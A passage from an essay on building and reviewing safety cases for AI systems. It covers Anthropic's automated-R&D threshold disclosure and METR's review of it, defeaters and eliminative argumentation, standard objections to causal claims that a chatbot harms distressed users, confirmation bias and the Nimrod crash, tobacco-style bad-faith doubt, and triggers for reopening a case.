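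Anthropic changed its position in November. thezvi quotes an update to the company's share-offering documents, issued the day after Mythos 5.2 came out, in which Anthropic says that it has met the threshold. Its policy applies when it observes or expects a certain acceleration, and Anthropic based this decision on what it expects from future models. The September statement may still have been accurate about what the measures had shown by then. But a board that had read it as a finding that AI was not greatly accelerating the work would have had to reverse its view within seven weeks. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

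Outsiders can't settle the question, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risk. If he is right, publishing a complete safety case on this subject would be dangerous, and the alternative is to let independent reviewers see everything and publish their conclusions. METR's researchers had much of that access but still report that several readings of the evidence are plausible.

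## Recording objections and answering them

Reviewers will object to parts of any safety case about M, and its author will be able to answer some of the objections. If the case doesn't record the objections and answers, the next reviewer has to start again, and the author can quietly drop the objections that have no good answer. Safety engineers record each objection as a "defeater", which is a reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence, or the step from the evidence to the claim.

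### What a doubt does to a claim

*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) sets out rules for handling defeaters, which are doubts about the case. A reviewer can start with a remark as vague as "I think there is something wrong here". Someone then investigates and either dismisses the doubt or turns it into a specific claim with its own argument and evidence.

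A safety case might use hospital records to argue that M causes psychiatric admissions. A reviewer might doubt the claim, because another study found no extra admissions among users. They might doubt the evidence, because doctors asked about chatbots only when patients had delusions. Or they might doubt the step from the evidence to the claim, because distressed people may seek out M. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) uses "rebutting defeater" for evidence that contradicts a claim and "undercutting defeater" for a gap or flaw in the claim's support.

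Until someone resolves a defeater, the claim it affects counts as "unsupported", and so does every claim that depends on it. An unsupported claim may still be true. A developer who finds a fatal flaw in a study that appears to show that M causes admissions has removed one reason to think M is dangerous, but has given no reason to think it is safe. Concluding from the flaw that M is harmless would be the fallacy of denying the antecedent.

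| State of the doubt | What has happened | Effect on the claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refuted | Evidence shows that the doubt is mistaken | The claim stands, and the doubt stays on record as a comment |
| Sustained | Evidence shows that the doubt is right | The author has to revise the argument, and perhaps the product |
| Accepted as residual | Someone justifies tolerating the doubt | The claim stands, with the doubt listed beside it |
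| Open | Nobody has settled the matter | The claim is unsupported |

The easiest way to finish a case is to accept a doubt as residual, because the doubt then counts as false under the rules. Bloomfield and colleagues require a written justification that the risk is tolerable, but an author in a hurry could write one for almost any doubt. In other industries, according to Feakins and colleagues, a named "risk owner" decides whether to accept a remaining risk or spend more on reducing it. For M, the risk owner should be someone other than the case's author.

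### Following one objection

In the example from the section on confounding, 40% of 10,000 users and 10% of 10,000 non-users were distressed beforehand, and without M the yearly risk of harm was 5% for distressed people and 1% for everyone else. This time, suppose M raises the risk to 9% for distressed users and has no effect on the others. Then 420 users and 140 non-users come to harm that year, a ratio of 3.0.

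The developer objects that the users were already vulnerable. That alone is not a reason to doubt the argument, so the author asks the developer to be specific. The revised objection is that more users than non-users were distressed beforehand, and that this explains the gap. This is a defeater for the step from the gap to M, and it is partly right. The author therefore replaces the crude comparison with one that adjusts for answers to a questionnaire that everyone completed before the study began, and the ratio falls to 2.4.

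The developer then raises a new defeater against the revised argument. The questionnaire misses a fifth of distressed people and wrongly flags a tenth of the others, so some confounding remains. In response, the author has clinicians interview a random sample of both groups, finds out how often the questionnaire is wrong, and corrects for the errors. The ratio falls again, to 1.6.

The developer could then object that clinicians miss people too. If a generous allowance for their mistakes still leaves the ratio well above 1, the risk owner can accept this doubt as residual. If it doesn't, the doubt and the case both stay open. If the developer's evidence came from ten-minute appointments, the author could also attack the objection directly by pointing out that the study's interviews lasted an hour. Bloomfield and colleagues call this kind of reply a second-level defeater, because it targets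 the first defeater or its support. They accept chains of defeaters as long as each one raises a new concern rather than only denying the previous one.

The developer's first remark is still true, because 360 of the 420 harmed users were distressed before they started. But only 200 of those 360 would have been harmed without M, so M harmed the other 160. Their vulnerability is part of how M harms people. Courts in England and the United States likewise don't excuse a defendant just because the person he injured was unusually fragile. The author should narrow the claim to distressed users, whose risk M nearly doubles.

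### Arguing by elimination

Some engineers build a whole case out of defeaters, a method called eliminative argumentation. They start from the claim that the system is unsafe and try to refute every reason it might be. Bloomfield and colleagues trace the idea to Francis Bacon, who proposed in 1620 that scientists could establish a theory by refuting all the reasons it might be false.

One example is a newly installed electric light, which could be faulty because of the bulb, the switch or the wiring. An electrician who rules out all three seems to have shown that the light works. A reviewer then objects that the list is incomplete, because a part that works today may soon fail. Evidence that the bulb is a long-life LED answers this objection for the bulb but not for the switch or the wiring, so the objection remains unresolved.

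This method works fairly well for a claim that M causes harm, because the other explanations for a gap in admissions fall into a few known groups, such as chance, mismeasurement and confounding. The argument tree for M has a branch for each group. However, confounding could involve any number of factors, including some nobody has thought of. A claim that M is harmless is harder to defend by elimination because the author has to list every way M could hurt someone.

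### Five standard objections

The same few objections come up whenever someone makes a causal claim about harm from AI. The table leaves out the objection that another model would have done the same, which is a dispute about the comparator.

| Objection | What would answer it | What would not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The users were already vulnerable | Equally distressed non-users came to less harm | The psychiatric histories of harmed users alone |
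| The study tested an older model | Evidence that both versions treat distressed users alike, or a new study | Higher scores on general benchmarks |
| People reported their own outcomes | Medical records for a sample of both groups | A larger survey |
| The analyst chose among many analyses | A plan registered before anyone saw the data, or the results of every reasonable analysis | A good reason, written afterwards, for the chosen analysis |
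| The developer holds the data | Outsiders' own analysis of the full logs | A summary, or a sample that the developer picked |

**An older model.** A study of version 2 of M supports a claim about version 3 only if someone has examined what changed. Bloomfield and Rushby apply similar reasoning to software testing. In their example, engineers have checked the tool that judges their test results, but only against the previous version of a system, and the requirements have since changed a little. Because the check didn't cover the changed requirements, Bloomfield and Rushby give it no weight unless someone can show that the changes don't matter.

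If a developer updates a product faster than researchers can publish, this objection could defeat every study of it. A developer who raises the objection should therefore have to explain what changed and why the change would protect distressed users. A study that found version 2 harmless is no better as evidence about version 3 than a study that found it harmful. Even after version 2 is withdrawn, a finding that it hurt people remains true and matters to those people.

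**Self-reported outcomes.** Suppose 5% of M's users and 5% of non-users have a crisis in a year. Users have read about chatbots and psychosis, so they report 90% of their crises, while non-users report 60%. The survey will find rates of 4.5% and 3%, a ratio of 1.5, even though M has no effect. A survey ten times as large would find the same ratio with a narrower confidence interval. Checking the answers of some people in each group against their hospital records would reveal the difference in reporting.

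Loneliness can't be checked against records, so asking people is the best measure available. Someone who objects to self-report in such a study should have to explain why users and non-users would misreport their loneliness differently, since random errors usually shrink the measured difference between groups.

An analyst can analyze the same data in many ways, depending on who counts as a heavy user, which outcome they use, how long they follow people and what they adjust for. If M has no effect and the analyst tries 20 independent analyses, there is a 40% chance that at least one will show a statistically significant harm. The same freedom helps a developer. If M's added risk were exactly at the margin, one unbiased analysis would wrongly pass M 2.5% of the time, but at least one of ten such independent analyses would do so 22% of the time.

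Honest analysts can reach different results from the same data. In a project published in 2018, 29 teams analysed the same data on whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Their estimates ranged from slightly lower odds for those players to almost three times the odds, and 20 of the teams found a statistically significant effect. A board that had seen only one of the 29 reports would not have known how much the answer depended on the analyst.

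Registering a plan in advance is less convincing when the data already exist, because the analyst may have looked at them first. The registration should therefore record who had access to the data and when.

**The developer's data.** M's developer has the usage logs and could give critics a favourable extract or nothing. Publishing all the logs would expose users' private conversations, but outsiders can check the results in other ways. For example, outside researchers can write their analysis using artificial records, then run it on the real logs at the developer's premises while an auditor confirms that the logs are complete. The researchers also need the right to publish whatever they find.

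If the developer refuses, that isn't evidence that M causes harm, but the developer can't then complain that its critics lack good data on use. The developer bears the burden of proof in a safety case, so the missing data counts against the claim that M is safe.

### Do authors look only for support?

The engineer Nancy Leveson objects to the whole method. According to *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025), one problem she identifies is confirmation bias, which leads people who write safety cases to look for evidence that supports conclusions they have already reached. The best-known example is the Nimrod aircraft that crashed in 2006, and Haddon-Cave described his inquiry's findings in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017).

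All 14 people on board a British military aircraft died after leaking fuel caught fire on a hot pipe in an area without automatic fire suppression. The Ministry of Defence had paid the aircraft's manufacturers to write its safety case. The crews and engineers who worked with the aircraft took no part, and few of them knew the safety case existed. Those responsible signed it off "during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon", although it left 40% of the risks unresolved or badly handled, including the one that destroyed the aircraft.

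The official review, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. Developers of a popular chatbot might similarly assume it is safe because it has millions of satisfied users. Those users are evidence against a common and obvious harm, but only weak evidence against a rare one that nobody has counted.

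Leveson's alternative is for regulators to prescribe what developers must do. In *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, a post to a system safety mailing list, Leveson (2014) argued that confirmation bias can't affect developers who have to follow a set process, because they don't choose which information to provide. This argument has some merit, and a registered analysis works for the same reason. But nobody has yet written a set process for measuring whether a chatbot causes psychiatric crises, and whoever writes one could also be biased. A contributor to the same mailing list, in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, saw no systematic bias among safety case assessors and complained instead about an international standard's weak requirements for reusing old software.

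Leveson also wrote that some industries that use safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* attributes much of the attention her paper received to this statement. The higher rates don't show that safety cases cause accidents. Drilling for oil at sea is dangerous, and governments often require safety cases in an industry because it has had a disaster. A crude comparison of chatbot users with non-users has the same weakness.

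Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, says researchers have shown that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of confirmation bias. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins defend safety cases against some other criticisms but accept that this one is credible. Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases invaluable if people use them properly. He proposed renaming them "Risk Cases" so that the people writing them would think about managing risk instead of assuming safety, but Feakins and colleagues report that the Ministry of Defence rejected the idea.

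### The criticism of frontier AI safety cases

Habli and his two co-authors dismissed the complaint that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development, because it was untrue of the industries they knew. Habli makes much the same complaint about frontier AI in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (March 2026), written with Feakins and Morgan. They warn that arguing for a model's safety only at release could lead to the "paper safety" that Haddon-Cave condemned. They praise the rigour of the proposed tests and don't accuse the frontier AI researchers of aiming for a rubber stamp.

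Their remedy is to start the case before training and maintain it until the developer retires the model. M's developer would keep a log of hazards from the beginning. If engineers noticed during training that M flattered its users, they would record the problem, their changes, the remaining risk and who accepted it. Such a log would make it harder for an author to leave out awkward facts, because colleagues would have written them down before anyone knew how the argument would turn out.

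Feakins and colleagues also object to how narrowly some AI safety cases define harm. One influential framework considers only catastrophes that cause thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. The 300 extra admissions a year in the claim about version 3 of M would not count, so a developer could complete a sound safety case under that definition without examining whether its chatbot makes people ill.

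The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has argued that safety cases harm how developers think, and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence throughout development. This is only a partial answer, because people collecting evidence for a safety case still know which conclusion their employer wants.

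A thorough record of development can't settle a causal claim about harm to people, because a carefully built chatbot can still leave some users worse off. The safety case also needs studies of users, and investigators can use a hazard log to decide which outcomes to measure.

### Reviewers who argue the other side

Independent reviewers are the usual protection against an author's bias, but Bloomfield and Rushby note that reviewers tend to get involved late. Reviewers may also check the wrong things. Haddon-Cave cites evidence to the Ladbroke Grove rail crash inquiry that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. A reviewer could similarly confirm that every claim about M has a document attached without checking whether any of the studies dealt with confounding.

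Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that a separate team write a countercase, an argument that the main claim is false. If the claim is that M is harmless, this team would try to show that M causes admissions. Its task is easier than the author's, because one strong defeater can defeat a claim of safety. A team with no contact with the author may waste time on irrelevant objections, so it should start from the same list of claims. It also needs access to the raw data and the right to run its own registered analysis, or it can only criticise the author's choices.

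Engineers disagree about whether the final reviewers should see the defeaters. Bloomfield et al. quote a colleague who says that an assurance argument is "a brief, not a debate", and their software can hide defeaters. Hiding them makes sense when an engineer has fixed a simple mistake. But when the claim is about harm to people and experts disagree, the reviewers should see every serious objection and its answer, because much of their job is judging how good those answers are.

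### Doubt raised in bad faith

The tobacco industry showed how a company can use objections to delay a conclusion indefinitely. In January 1954, American cigarette makers placed an advertisement in more than 400 newspapers that said there was no proof that cigarettes caused lung cancer and promised to support research. In 1969, an executive at Brown & Williamson wrote in an internal memo that "doubt is our product". In 2006, a federal judge ruled that the companies had deceived the public for decades about the dangers of smoking.

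A company that wants to sell M could use the rules for defeaters in the same way. Under those rules, even a vague doubt makes a claim unsupported until someone resolves the doubt. This is a sensible precaution when the claim is that M is safe, but when the claim is that M causes harm, it lets the company block the conclusion by raising one doubt after another.

Objections from people with money at stake are still worth answering, because some of them are good. Ronald Fisher was a paid consultant to tobacco manufacturers when he proposed his genetic explanation for lung cancer in smokers, but researchers could test the idea and learned something by doing so. The tobacco companies were at fault for continuing to deny the link between smoking and lung cancer after researchers had answered the objections to it.

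The record keeper should therefore judge objectors by their actions rather than their motives. Each objector should have to say, by a fixed date, which step they doubt and what evidence would satisfy them. If they get that evidence, they should have to withdraw the objection or find a specific fault in the answer. A doubt that nobody will make specific can stay on record without blocking the claim. Keeping refuted defeaters on record also helps, because anyone who raises one again can be shown the earlier answer.

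Claims of harm and claims of safety also have to meet the same standard. A developer that dismisses a survey linking M to depression because the symptoms were self-reported can't then cite its own survey of how much better users feel. Critics sometimes do the reverse. In the Danish psychiatric records, researchers found 38 patients with possible harm from chatbots and 32 whose use seemed constructive. Anyone who treats the 38 as evidence that chatbots hurt patients has to treat the 32 as evidence that they help. People can check an objection by asking whether they would still raise it if the same study had found the opposite result.

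### When to reopen a case

Haddon-Cave complained that safety cases "languish on shelves" after approval. The Ministry of Defence's *System Safety Risk Management* (2019) requires engineers to review and challenge safety arguments throughout the equipment's life, and to question the methods behind a risk assessment as well as its results. For an AI model, the author can list in advance which events will reopen the case and which parts each event affects.

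| Event | What to check again |
| --- | --- |
| The developer updates M or adds a feature such as memory | Whether earlier studies still apply |
| M reaches new users, for example because it drops an age limit | The population, and the risk without M |
| A rival model appears, closes or changes its safeguards | The comparator |
| A new study contradicts an old one | The branch it concerns and every claim above it |
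| An accepted doubt turns out to be larger than expected | The decision to accept it |
| Reports of harm pass a level fixed in advance | The whole case |

A developer that updates M every week can't commission a hospital study each time. It could instead run every new version through a fixed set of simulated conversations with distressed users, and reopen the case if the scores change by more than a stated amount. It should compare each version with the last one that investigators studied in people, not with the previous week's, so that small changes can't add up unnoticed.

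Setting a higher level for reports of harm reduces false alarms but delays the detection of real increases. Suppose M's developer receives about 100 reports of crises a week and use stays constant. If it reopens the case after any week with more than 120 reports, chance alone will trigger a review about once a year. Raising the level to 130 cuts false alarms to about one a decade, but a real increase of 15% would then take about three months, on average, to trigger a review. The developer could catch such an increase sooner by also checking monthly totals, because they vary less by chance, relative to their size, than weekly counts do.

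Some changes happen without any noticeable event. People may come to rely on M more each year, or stop seeing friends they used to see, while the model stays the same. The case should therefore also expire on a fixed date. Haddon-Cave found that safety cases for old military aircraft often described the aircraft as originally designed and ignored decades of wear. A study of people in their first month with M could become outdated in a similar way.
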